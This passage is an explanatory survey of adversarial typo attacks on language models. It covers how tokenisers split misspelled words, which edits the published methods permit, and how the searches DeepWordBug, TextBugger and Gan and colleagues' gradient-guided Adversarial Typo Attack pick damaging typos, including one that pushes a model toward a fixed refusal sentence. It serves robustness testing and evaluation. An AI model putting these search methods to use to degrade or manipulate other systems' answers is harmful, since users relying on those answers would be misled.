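# Adversarial typos as a test of worst-case input noise for large language models

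## What an adversarial typo is and why models are sensitive to spelling

An adversarial typo is a small spelling or spacing error that resembles an ordinary typing mistake but was found by searching for errors that make a language model fail. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) opens with a word problem about the novels that a writer named Regina wrote this year and last. The problem contains two typos, "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has", which most people would read past. The model, working in steps, writes "A" instead of Regina's name in the first step, reverses the relation between this year's novels and last year's in the second, and gives the wrong final answer. Gan and colleagues attribute the failure to the two typos.

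A typo such as "yar" is natural noise if someone types it by accident or if it is generated at random to resemble accidental errors. The same typo is adversarial if a search tried many possible typos and selected this one for the harm it did. The goal of the search is to find worst-case noise, the most harmful input within a stated set of permitted changes.

### How one letter changes what the model receives

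Most language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words and all come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies a row in a table of vectors, and the model computes with those vectors. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that what gets into the vocabulary depends mostly on frequency, so a common word usually has its own token, while a rarer one is split into several.

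A common way to build the list is byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted from a data-compression method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats the counting and joining for a chosen number of rounds. In their toy example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and four rounds produce, in order, a word-final "r", "lo", "low" and a word-final "er". The word "lower" is not in the training text, but these merges can still build it from "low" and "er".

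If a typist hits P instead of the neighboring O, "lower" becomes "lpwer". The misspelled word contains no "lo", so the merge that forms "lo" cannot apply, and neither can the merge that builds "low" from it. The tokenizer is left with "l", "p", "w" and "er". Changing one letter has turned two tokens into four and removed "low", the token that carried most of the meaning.

Real tokenisers behave in the same way. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", a single token that becomes "you" and "neg" when mistyped as "youneg". In *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly", also a single token, becomes "ass" and "sembly" when an extra "s" is added. The first typo introduces "you", a very common token with a different meaning, while the second introduces "sembly", a rare token that the model has had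 little training on.

A token's number doesn't encode its spelling, and the vector a model learns for a word may not be close to the vectors of the word's parts. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, found a cosine similarity of 0.21 between "assignment" and "assign" plus "ment", and of 0.13 between "import" and "im" plus "port" (1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles). So a model has to learn from its training text that "you" followed by "neg" probably stands for "young". Models often learn this, and larger ones are better at it, but Chai and colleagues found errors at every size they tested.

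*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs in which every natural word stays a single token. This fits the explanation above, but tokenisers split rare words more often than common ones, and rarity alone might make an input harder. Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokeniser's effect by training fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, starting values and data mix, but different tokenisers. On simple English questions with typos, spacing errors and similar noise, the models lost between 10% and 19% of their original accuracy, so the choice of tokeniser affects how well a model handles such noise.

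Breaking up familiar words probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The model in that set that works on raw bytes, and so has no familiar words to break up, lost 14%, close to the average of 15%. (It did much better on a separate group of English spelling and grammar errors, losing 4% where the average was 11%.) And when the experimenters changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models got it wrong, even though both words exist as single tokens and the typo therefore broke nothing up.

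### Loss, gradient and access to the model

A search needs a number to push up or down, and that number is the loss. Gan and colleagues use the negative log-probability of a chosen target text *T* given the edited question *Q*:

$$\mathcal{L}(T \mid Q) = -\log p(T \mid Q)$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the model gives the target a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when the probability is one in a hundred. An attack can try to raise the loss of the right answer or, as Gan and colleagues do, lower the loss of a text the user does not want.

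The gradient is the set of slopes of the loss, which show how fast the loss would change if each number in the input's vectors moved slightly. Steep slopes at a word suggest that an edit there will have a large effect, but they don't guarantee it, because a letter can't change slightly. The gradient is attractive because it takes little computation. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that, for a model that reads characters, one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate which single replacement would raise the loss most.

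Whether a tester can compute gradients depends on their access to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights or gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs and sometimes their probabilities. A transfer attack is built on one model and tried unchanged on another. Gan and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 this way, reusing questions they had edited to attack the much smaller Mistral-7B.

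### Step-by-step answers and the three test sets

The model in the Regina example wrote out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. This is usually triggered by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the end of the question. It helps with problems that take several operations, but it also gives a typo more chances to cause a wrong answer, because an error in one step carries into the next. Gan and colleagues edited only the question and any answer options, not the trigger line.

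They drew their questions from three public test sets, which come up throughout the literature on typos.

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. In one, Archie buys a bag of 30 sticks of beef jerky for $3 off the normal price of $18, and the model has to give the price per stick in cents (50). One of the edits found by search changes "beef" to "beec".

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a mix of reasoning tasks. One item asks whether "Petr Cech was safe at first" is plausible. Answering requires knowing that Cech was a football goalkeeper and that "safe at first" is a baseball phrase. The adversarial typo changes "safe" to "szfe".

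MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A sample question asks which of four things an objective should *not* be: broad, achievable, measurable or time-bound. The attack changes "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound", so the typo is in one of the answer options.

A benchmark's answer format affects how to interpret a fall in accuracy. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses blindly still scores about 25%. On GSM8K, the model must produce the number itself, so blind guessing scores close to 0%.

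### From translation systems to questions

The early results come from machine translation. Their scores are too old to estimate how a current model would perform, but the results show a difference between natural and artificial errors that every later test has to account for.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, took systems that translated French, German and Czech into English and corrupted the source text. For natural noise they collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edit histories and from the writing of language learners, then put a mistake in place of every word for which they had one. For synthetic noise they applied rules. One rule swapped two letters inside each word of four letters or more; another replaced a letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard; two more shuffled letters wholesale. They scored the output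 with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. The German results for three systems:

| System | Works on | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | words built up from characters | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | characters | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | byte-pair tokens | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

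The token-based system's performance fell furthest, but the two character-based systems also collapsed. All three had trained on clean text, which is another reason not to attribute the whole effect to tokenisation. A German speaker easily translated a scrambled passage that the systems could not, though this was only one speaker and one passage.

The natural errors look milder than the keyboard typos, but this difference doesn't show much. Belinkov and Bisk had recorded mistakes for only about 40% of the words in the German test set, whereas the keyboard rule put a typo in every word, which no honest user does.

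Their more durable finding is that training on synthetic typos may not help a model handle natural errors. A German charCNN model trained on keyboard typos scored 33.28 on keyboard typos but only 13.88 on natural errors, no better than the 14.02 it scored without that training. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural errors by hand and found that roughly a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters. Their synthetic rules produced neither kind. Other synthetic noise can help, though. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used a different mixture that included insertions, and recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors.

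Belinkov and Bisk described their noise as adversarial and black-box, but by the definitions above it was natural typo noise, some real and some imitated, because they did not use a search to choose the errors.

Researchers first searched for adversarial typos in text classifiers, which sort text into categories. In *HotFlip* (2017), Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradients to attack a classifier that read characters, and showed cases where changing a single character changed the category. They argued that full knowledge of the model allows worst-case attacks, which reveal much larger weaknesses than earlier black-box rules of thumb.

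Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, argued by contrast that ordinary people posting on social media cannot see inside the model, and that realistic attacks are crude, such as writing "Hilter" to get past a filter. They collected such tricks, including keyboard typos, and applied them to randomly chosen words in the input of RoBERTa, then a leading language model. Every trick lowered its scores on every task.

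By 2023, researchers had begun adding typos to questions put to large language models. *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs* (2023) imitated users' typing errors with inputs such as "Georggge Washington diiied", and Chai and colleagues added character noise to benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K. Gan and colleagues then combined the two lines of work by using a gradient-guided search to choose among ordinary keyboard slips in reasoning questions. Eight edits per question cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 19.2%.

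### Two reasons to run the test

People run such tests for two purposes, and the same result means different things for each.

One is to estimate how badly honest users' errors could hurt. The permitted errors should then be ones that people really make, at a rate at which they make them. White-box access is perfectly fair here even though no user has it, because the tester is only using it to find the bad cases quickly. But the resulting figure is a bad case and says little about the usual one. (Nor is it certain to be the worst: a search that samples its candidates can miss something more harmful.)

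The other purpose is to estimate what a deliberate attacker could do, which depends heavily on their access to the model. An attacker who cannot see the weights has to work from the model's outputs or hope that typos found on another model also work on this one. But an attacker isn't limited to plausible typos. Eger and Benz's catalogue includes punctuation inserted inside words and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, so a test confined to typos may understate the danger. A spammer has an obvious motive to misspell, but someone asking for help with arithmetic doesn't, so the threat there only makes sense if a third party controls the text that reaches the model.

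Gan and colleagues use only four kinds of typo in order to imitate real users, and they present "yar" and "haas" as a user's mistakes, but they choose their edits with an adversarial attack. Accuracy under an attack can be much lower than accuracy on random typos. Suppose that every question in a test set allows 1,000 different single typos and that exactly one of them makes the model fail. Accuracy will be zero under a search that tries them all, but a user who makes one of those typos at random will get the right answer 99.9% of the time.

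## Choosing which typos to allow

The result of a search for harmful typos depends on which changes the tester permits as well as on the model. The search will find edits that turn the question into a different one if the permitted set is too loose, but a set that is too tight will leave out errors that people make every day.

### All texts within k edits

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, use a very broad definition. They measure how far apart two texts are by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are each at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. For a text *S* and an edit budget *k*, the permitted set is every text no further than *k* away:

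$$\mathcal{S}_k(S) = \{S' : d_{\text{lev}}(S, S') \le k\}$$

They call a model *k*-robust at *S* if it gives the same output for every text in this set. Any text in the set that changes the output is an adversarial example.

To list every string within one edit of a word, they put an empty slot before, between and after the letters. The word "hello" then has five letters and six slots, or eleven positions. Filling a slot is an insertion, emptying a letter's position is a deletion, and overwriting a letter is a replacement. With 26 lower-case letters and a blank to choose from at each position, there are 11 × 27 = 297 combinations. Some give the same string (deleting either "l" gives "helo"), which leaves 281 different strings, including "hello" itself.

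The set of possible texts grows too quickly with the edit budget for anyone to try them all. For a 200-character question written with 26 letters and the space, their formula gives an upper limit of about 11,000 texts for one edit, 127 million for two and 3 × 10³² for eight.

Levenshtein distance is an awkward measure of typing errors. It counts typing "from" for "form" as two edits, although it is one slip of the fingers. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) and *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) both count a swap of adjacent letters as one edit. The choice of alphabet also matters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attack can insert any character that occurs in the test set, so "Hel!o" may be as close to "Hello" as "Helo" is. Levenshtein distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning, since "now" and "not" are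 one edit apart.

The four methods permit quite different things:

| Method | Permitted edits | Off limits | Edits per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | insert, delete or replace any character, spaces included | nothing | up to 10 (20 for long news texts) |
| Gan and colleagues | neighbouring key, doubled letter, omitted letter, extra space | doubled digits | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
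| Pruthi and colleagues | neighbouring key, added letter, dropped letter, swap | first and last letters, words under four letters, very common words | 1 or 2 |
| Jones and colleagues | inserted, deleted or replaced letter, swap | first and last letters | one in every word |

### The mistake dictionary

Gan and colleagues define the typos they allow with a mistake dictionary, which lists typing errors for each letter. The attack picks a letter in the question and then picks one of that letter's errors at random.

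The entries cover four kinds of error. A typist may hit a neighbouring key, so "s" can become "a", "w", "d", "z" or "x". A typist may also press a key twice, as in "floop" for "flop", miss a letter, as in "ovr" for "over", or add an extra space. Doubling applies only to words, on the grounds that people usually notice and correct a repeated digit.

The number of dictionary entries for each type of error affects how often that error comes up. If "s" has five entries for neighbouring keys and one each for doubling, omission and a space, a uniform draw produces a wrong key five times in eight. This matters less for searched typos, because the search keeps the most harmful candidate, but it determines the mix of errors in a random-edit control.

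Gan and colleagues leave out shuffled words, inserted abbreviations, random capitals and "leet" letters, which are digits or symbols that look like letters, such as "3" for "e". They say people usually notice and easily correct these errors, but accept that such errors might damage a model's reasoning more. They don't give any counts to support the distinction, and they don't mention swapped letters such as "teh", although both Pruthi and Jones include swaps.

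The extra-space typo also needs a clearer rule. Gan and colleagues describe it as several spaces *between* words, which are easy to miss, but their examples include "jer kg" for "jerky" and "object ve" for "objective", where the space breaks a word in two. Anyone who reuses the dictionary should specify which kind they mean and report the two separately.

### The Pruthi–Jones constraints and the reading research behind them

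Abad Rocamora and colleagues collected five restrictions from the work of Pruthi and Jones, and named them the Pruthi–Jones constraints. An attack that follows them may not:

- edit the first letter of a word;
- edit the last letter of a word;
- edit a word of fewer than four letters;
- edit the same word twice;
- edit or insert anything except lowercase English letters.

The short-word rule comes only from Pruthi, since examples from Jones and colleagues misspell "the" and "was". Defences that work under these constraints can fail if a tester relaxes even one.

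The constraints rule out some of the typos that Gan and colleagues' attack found. They allow "yar" for "year" and "szfe" for "safe". They exclude "haas" for "has" because the original word has only three letters, and "beec" for "beef" because the error is in the last letter.

These restrictions don't necessarily make the permitted set small. Jones and colleagues calculate that "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. With its outer letters fixed, "the" has 78 forms: 51 with an inserted letter, 25 with a replaced letter, one with a deletion, and the correct spelling. "Was" also has 78, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. Multiplying the four numbers gives the total. The film reviews in one of their test sets average about 10⁹⁷ permitted versions each. Pruthi's limit of two misspelt words per review reduces that average to 5 million.

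Pruthi and colleagues justify protecting the outer letters with research on reading. They cite Graham Rawlinson's 1976 thesis and Matt Davis's 2003 review of the evidence, which they summarise as showing that people can understand text with jumbled letters inside the words if the first and last letters stay in place.

This support is weaker than it looks. A jumbled word still contains all its letters, whereas a typo that drops or replaces a letter removes information. Readers can also understand a word and still notice that something is wrong with it. Nor does the rule always allow the more readable text. Jones and colleagues permit "thae mvie wis misreable" and forbid "th movie as miserable", which most people would probably find easier to read.

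Eger and Benz also wanted errors that people can read through, but they reached the opposite conclusion about last letters. One of their attacks removes the final letter of a word, producing "Adversaria attack are harmles", and they cite research suggesting that people easily predict how a word will end. They agree about jumbling, and include an attack that shuffles every letter of a word only for completeness, without assuming that people can read the result.

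### Which errors people make and leave in

A keyboard layout shows which slips are possible, but not which are common. For that, a tester needs records of real errors.

Edit histories are one source of typos. Eger and Benz reuse the Wikipedia errors that Belinkov and Bisk collected, which include phonetic spellings, omissions, wrong word endings and swapped keys. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) points to two more collections, one from Japanese Wikipedia and a multilingual one from the revision histories of software projects on GitHub.

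These histories are useful because they record errors that the writer left in. They include an error only if somebody saved it and somebody later fixed it, so they exclude slips that typists corrected immediately and errors that nobody has noticed. Gan and colleagues' dictionary covers the omissions in these collections, but it has no entries for phonetic spellings or swapped letters.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared their list of Korean typos with 729,755 annotated errors from AI-Hub, a South Korean data platform.

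Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into square syllable blocks. The block 감 ("gam") contains the jamo ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ, and the typist presses a key for each one. A slip can therefore happen inside what looks like a single character. These are the shares among the errors made at a keyboard:

| Error | Example | Share of keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | two words run together | 43.5% |
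| Wrong jamo | 감 becomes 검 | 39.5% |
| Missing final consonant | 감 becomes 가 | 19.6% |
| Repeated jamo | a stray jamo follows the block | 12.9% |
| Jamo in the wrong order | 감 becomes ㄱㅁㅏ | 3.9% |
| None of these | | 0.9% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because one error can have several labels.)

The most common error in the table is a missing space, at 43.5%. Gan and colleagues' attack can add a space but never remove one. Korean has different spacing rules from English, so the percentage doesn't carry over, but it suggests that the dictionary should include words run together. The collection's title describes it as data on high-frequency errors, so it may under-represent rare ones.

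Common typos aren't always the harmful ones. Lee and Lee added typos at random to the questions of a Korean multiple-choice benchmark. A small Korean–English model, EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, scored 41.9% on clean questions, 41.7% with missing spaces and 38.4% with jamo in the wrong order. A test that weights all five error types equally gives jamo-order errors a fifth of the weight, though they make up only about one in 25 real typos. Equal weighting is reasonable when looking for bad cases, but it will overstate how much typos harm results for typical users.

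### How Korean and Japanese change the error set

Most earlier typo tests, including the multilingual generator MulTypo, edit the characters that appear on the screen. In Korean, this can badly misstate the size of an error. If a typist presses two keys in the wrong order, 감 can become ㄱㅁㅏ, which replaces one visible character with three different ones, a Levenshtein distance of 3. If the typist misses the last key, 감 becomes 가, a correct syllable whose form doesn't show that a letter is missing.

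Japanese typists usually enter the sound of a word in Roman letters, and a program called an input method editor converts it into Japanese script. One wrong key can change the whole conversion. Mibayashi and Ohshima give the example of "noseru", which becomes 乗せる ("place on"). If the typist hits "t" instead of "r", the input is "nosetu", which becomes の節, an unrelated phrase that shares no characters with the intended word.

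Japanese typists can make errors without pressing a wrong key. "Sanka" can become 参加 ("participation") or 酸化 ("oxidation"), and the typist may choose the wrong one from the list of conversions. A typist who forgets to switch off the input method editor can turn "minecraft" into a mixture of Japanese and Roman characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima also test full-width letters, where "AI" becomes "ＡＩ". The two look almost the same to a reader, but the computer receives different characters.

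For both languages, applying the edit budget to keystrokes, before conversion, makes more sense. Mibayashi and Ohshima's program does this only approximately. It replaces a vowel with any other vowel and a consonant with any other consonant, wherever they are on the keyboard, and it can swap two letters that are not next to each other. As a result, it produces some typos that few people would make.

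### When a typo changes the question

A realistic error can change a sentence's meaning, as when a writer picks the wrong Japanese word for "sanka". English typos can do this too, and a model that then gives a different answer may be right.

Gan and colleagues' "Tie-bound" typo has this problem. The MMLU question asks what an objective should *not* be, and the expected answer is "Broad", which a second edit changes to "Brod". Somebody who has learned that objectives should be measurable, achievable and time-bound will restore the missing "m", but somebody who hasn't could reasonably choose "Tie-bound" as the thing an objective shouldn't be. The "Tie-bound" typo has arguably given the question a second correct answer.

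Lee and Lee edit only the question, not the answer options, so that a fall in accuracy will show that the model failed to understand the question rather than that it had trouble matching its answer to a damaged option. Mibayashi and Ohshima do the same.

Which typos to allow also depends on the task. Pruthi and colleagues tested sentiment classification and paraphrase detection because changing one or two characters in those tasks doesn't change the correct label. A film review can usually lose a word without much damage because several others express the same sentiment, but an arithmetic problem may state each quantity only once.

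Numbers are therefore the most obvious danger. In the problem about Archie's beef jerky, a typist who hits 9 instead of 8 raises the price of the bag from $18 to $19, and the correct answer from 50 cents to 53⅓. Gan and colleagues rule out doubled digits but don't mention a wrong or missing digit. (Their procedure picks a "letter" to edit, which may exclude digits altogether.)

Names are often safe to misspell. In a math problem, for example, the arithmetic is the same whether the buyer is Archie or Archi. But a question about Jane and her sister Jan becomes confusing if "Jane" loses its last letter, and a question that relies on knowing who Petr Cech is becomes harder if "Cech" is misspelled.

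Negations, number words and comparisons can turn into other real words with a single slip:

| Intended word | Typo | Error | Do the Pruthi–Jones constraints block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | ever | omitted letter | yes, first letter |
| none | one | omitted letter | yes, first letter |
| not | nor | neighbouring key | yes, short word and last letter |
| eight | right | neighbouring key | yes, first letter |
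| four | for | omitted letter | no |
| least | last | omitted letter | no |

"Tie-bound" also satisfies the constraints. Even a typo that isn't a real word can be ambiguous. Jones and colleagues point out that "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt".

A search makes these problems worse. An edit that changes the correct answer reliably makes a model give the "wrong" one, so an attack that looks for wrong answers will tend to select such edits. A sample of random typos may look harmless while the searched typos contain many altered questions, so the check has to cover the texts that the search produced.

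### Checking the edited questions with readers

A program can do the first check. It should flag any edit to a digit, number word, name, negation or comparison, and any typo that is itself in the dictionary. For each remaining typo, it can list the real words that a permitted error could have turned into it, and flag the typo if there are several. Discarding every flagged question would make the test less realistic, because people do mistype numbers. It's better to score those questions separately, against the answer to the edited text.

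Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human readers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare the original and edited texts with a neural sentence encoder, which scores texts it treats as identical at 1. On one benchmark, their attack on the language model BERT averaged 1.55 character edits and scored 0.86. TextFooler, an attack that replaces whole words with near-synonyms, averaged 7.42 character edits and scored 0.88. A misspelling apparently lowers the score about as much as a different word does, although a person would usually recognise the misspelled word and might be misled by the different one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also report that the developers of another word-replacement attack found that 56.5% of their edits changed the meaning of the sentence.

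A workable check with human readers could go like this:

1. Show each reader the edited question without the original, and ask them to write down what they think the writer meant and then to answer it. Showing both versions would give the intended word away.
2. Give the clean version to other readers. Many exam questions are difficult, and a wrong answer only counts against the typo if people do better without it.
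3. Mix in questions with random typos and questions with none. Ask the readers whether they noticed any errors and, if so, whether the errors looked accidental.
4. Keep a question if the readers recover its meaning and the expected answer is still the only defensible one. Let another reader settle disagreements, and publish the number of questions dropped.

For specialist questions, the readers should include people who know the subject and people who don't, because "Tie-bound" may be obvious only to the first group.

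The sample needs to be fairly large. If readers check 100 randomly chosen questions and find none whose meaning changed, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That isn't negligible when a single edit per question lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by only 5.1 percentage points.

### Are these typos imperceptible?

Gan and colleagues describe their typos as imperceptible and write that such errors don't set off ordinary spelling or grammar checks. Those checks do miss typos that happen to be real words, and some programs miss an extra space, but any spell checker would flag the paper's own examples "juumps", "thr" and "ovr". Gan and colleagues support their claim with a measure of overlap and GPT-4's performance, and did not test it on readers.

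The overlap measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of items that two texts share divided by the number of different items in both together. Gan and colleagues report that it stays above 0.8 even with eight edits. Suppose the items are words, and the attack misspells *m* of the *n* different words in a question. Each misspelling removes one shared word and adds a new one, so the coefficient is

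$$J = \frac{n - m}{n + m}$$

The score is above 0.8 whenever fewer than one word in nine is misspelt, and most readers would notice typos at a much lower rate than that. The measure also ignores how bad a typo is, so changing "safe" to "szfe" gives the same score as changing it to "qqqq".

Short questions have much lower coefficients. With eight edits, the question about Petr Cech reads "Is the follwing sntence plausible? 'Petr Cech was szfe at firsst.'" Four of its eleven words are misspelt, which gives a coefficient of 0.47 for the question alone. The other four edits change no letters, so they are presumably extra spaces. The reported figures may be higher because other questions are longer, or because the comparison includes the worked examples in the prompt, which the attack does not change.

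A reader can understand a misspelt word and still notice the misspelling, so the typos' small effect on GPT-4 doesn't establish the claim that they are imperceptible, even if GPT-4 has human-level comprehension. GPT-4's resistance may also partly reflect poor transfer between models, because the attack chose its typos to harm Mistral-7B. The typos still had some effect on GPT-4, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 81% with eight edits.

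Pruthi and colleagues take the opposite view, that every change to a text is perceptible. Abad Rocamora and colleagues offer a more useful standard, in which an imperceptible attack should neither change a person's answer nor make them suspect an attack. A typo can meet both conditions even if the reader notices it, since people often see typos and rarely suspect a motive. Such typos are better described as "plausible" than "imperceptible", and their plausibility depends on how many there are as well as their type. One "szfe" in a question looks like an accident. Four misspellings in eleven words might still look like careless typing, but we would have to ask readers to find out.

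## Searching for the typos that do most harm

The film-review sentences that Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked average about 107 characters. By the same count as for "hello", a sentence of that length written with 26 letters and the space has 215 positions with 28 options each. One edit therefore gives at most 215 × 28 = 6,020 candidates, of which about 5,700 are different texts. Two edits give up to 37 million candidates.

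If the model can process a hundred candidates a second, the one-edit candidates take a minute and the two-edit candidates take more than four days. A test set of 1,000 such sentences would need nearly twelve years. Better programming won't remove the difficulty. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a result that finding the worst text is NP-hard even for simple classifiers, so no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

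Practical attacks evaluate only a small fraction of the candidate edits, running the model once on each edited text. They differ in how they choose which candidates to evaluate.

### Finding the words that matter first

Most words in a text have little effect on the model's output, so an attack can save effort by finding the important words and misspelling only those. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack on text classifiers that works in these two stages and needs only the classifier's output scores.

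The simplest of its four ways to score a word is to replace the word with the entry that a classifier uses for words outside its dictionary, and see how far the score *F* of the original prediction falls:

$$\text{score}(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_1, \ldots, \text{unknown}, \ldots, x_n)$$

The other three scores depend on word order. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score for "favorite" compares the predictions for "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my". The tail score compares the predictions for "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant". The combined score adds the two, with a weight on the tail score.

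DeepWordBug then works down the ranking, putting one random typo (a swap, replacement, deletion or insertion) in each word until it has used up the edit budget. For a text of *n* words, the ranking takes about *n* evaluations, however many words the attack misspells.

A random typo was good enough because one of the two target classifiers read whole words, so it treated "herat" and "hert" as the same unknown word. Gao and colleagues found that the kind of typo made little difference. A language model that reads tokens, however, receives a different sequence for almost every misspelling. Pruthi and colleagues found that classifiers reading word pieces or characters were more vulnerable than word-level ones, and attribute this to the larger number of distinct inputs an attacker can produce. An attack on a language model should therefore compare several misspellings of the same word.

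Gao and colleagues also tried ranking words by gradient. With up to 30 edits per Amazon review, their word-level classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 86.9% when they chose words by gradient, and to 36.2% when they used the combined score. They conclude that the gradient is probably a poor measure of a word's importance. The comparison somewhat favours their own scores, because replacing a word with "unknown" is almost exactly what a misspelling does to this classifier, whereas a gradient describes a very small change to the word's vector. Still, the result is a reason to check any gradient-based ranking against the model's output.

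### Choosing the best of several misspellings

TextBugger, the attack that Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, published later that year, does compare misspellings. With access to the weights, it ranks words by the gradient of the predicted class's score. Without access, it deletes each word in turn and measures the fall in the score. It then makes five versions of the top word, shown here for "foolish":

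- a space inside the word ("f oolish");
- a missing inner letter ("folish");
- two inner letters swapped ("fooilsh");
- a lookalike character or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish");
- a word with a similar meaning ("silly").

TextBugger tries all five candidate edits for a word, keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct class, and moves to the next word. It stops when the classifier's answer changes, and it fails if a sentence encoder scores the edited text as too different from the original. A typo test would drop the synonym and the lookalike characters, leaving about four candidates per word.

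To save time on long texts, the black-box version classifies each sentence on its own, ignores those that get a different label from the whole text, and starts with the sentence that supports the label most strongly. On film reviews averaging 216 words, Li and colleagues report that TextBugger took 33 seconds per review against Google's sentiment service, while DeepWordBug took 267. With 32-word snippets, the times were 14 and 35 seconds. TextBugger's advantage was smaller on the snippets for eight of the ten systems they attacked, as one would expect if much of the saving came from skipping sentences.

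Neither shortcut suits arithmetic questions very well. Ranking sentences fails because a sentence such as "Archie buys 1 bag" has no answer on its own. Deleting words still works, but the deletions that matter most will often be of numbers, and a typo in a number can change the correct answer.

### Trying every permitted typo, one edit at a time

Pruthi and colleagues skip the ranking and, for a one-edit attack, try every permitted typo until one changes the classifier's answer. For a two-edit attack, they keep the single typo that lowered the classifier's confidence most, then try every permitted typo in the remaining words. This search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available edit at each step and never undoes it.

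A greedy search needs fewer evaluations than a full search because it fixes the first edit before looking for the second. Take a sentence with ten editable words of six letters each. If the attack leaves the first and last letters in place and each key has five neighbours, a word allows 3 swaps, 4 omissions, 20 neighbouring-key substitutions and 130 insertions, or 157 typos. The first round tries 1,570 typos across the ten words and the second tries 1,413 in the other nine, for a total of 2,983 evaluations. Trying every pair of typos in different words would take about 1.1 million. In general, Pruthi and colleagues estimate that finding *m* edits in a sentence of length *l* takes on the order of *l* evaluations with the greedy search and *l*ᵐ with the full one.

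Most of the typos to try are insertions, because this attack can insert any letter. With a mistake dictionary, there are far fewer typos to try. If the 107-character sentence has 87 letters and 20 spaces, and every letter has eight dictionary entries, like the "s" in the earlier example, there are only about 700 single typos. A tester who permits only keyboard slips and uses a fairly small model can often try them all in each round.

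### The Adversarial Typo Attack, line by line

Gan and colleagues sample from the dictionary rather than trying everything in it. Their Adversarial Typo Attack takes a question, a mistake dictionary, a batch size *B* and a number of edits *E*. It also needs a number *k* that limits how many words it considers at a time. It runs as follows:

1. Compute the loss on the current question and the gradient of that loss.
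2. Rank the question's words by gradient and keep the top *k*.
3. Pick one of these words at random, each with the same chance.
4. Pick one of the word's letters at random.
5. Pick one of that letter's errors from the dictionary at random, and apply it to a copy of the current question.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are *B* edited copies.
7. Compute the loss for each copy and find the lowest.
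8. Replace the current question with that copy and return to step 1, until the attack has made *E* edits.

The attack uses the gradient only to narrow down which words to try. Step 7 chooses between candidate typos by their real loss, so a poor ranking will waste evaluations and may miss a harmful typo, but it can't make a harmless typo look harmful. The attack also ranks the words again after every edit, since a typo in one word can make another more important. DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words only once, on the clean text.

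Step 3 gives every word the same chance of being chosen and step 4 then picks a letter, so any particular typo is more likely in a three-letter word than in a ten-letter one. The attack can edit the same word twice, or even undo an earlier edit by dropping a letter it had doubled. Step 8 accepts the best candidate even if its loss is higher than the current question's, so an extra edit can make the attack weaker.

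Gan and colleagues don't report *k* or *B*, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose them. They also don't specify how to rank a word that consists of several tokens, each with its own gradient. One reasonable choice is to add up the lengths of the tokens' gradient vectors, but that favours words with many tokens. Using the largest length avoids this.

### Looking for a refusal and counting wrong answers

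The target *T* in the attack's loss is one fixed sentence, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The attack looks for the edited question that makes this sentence most likely. If *T* consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, this means minimising a sum with one term for each token:

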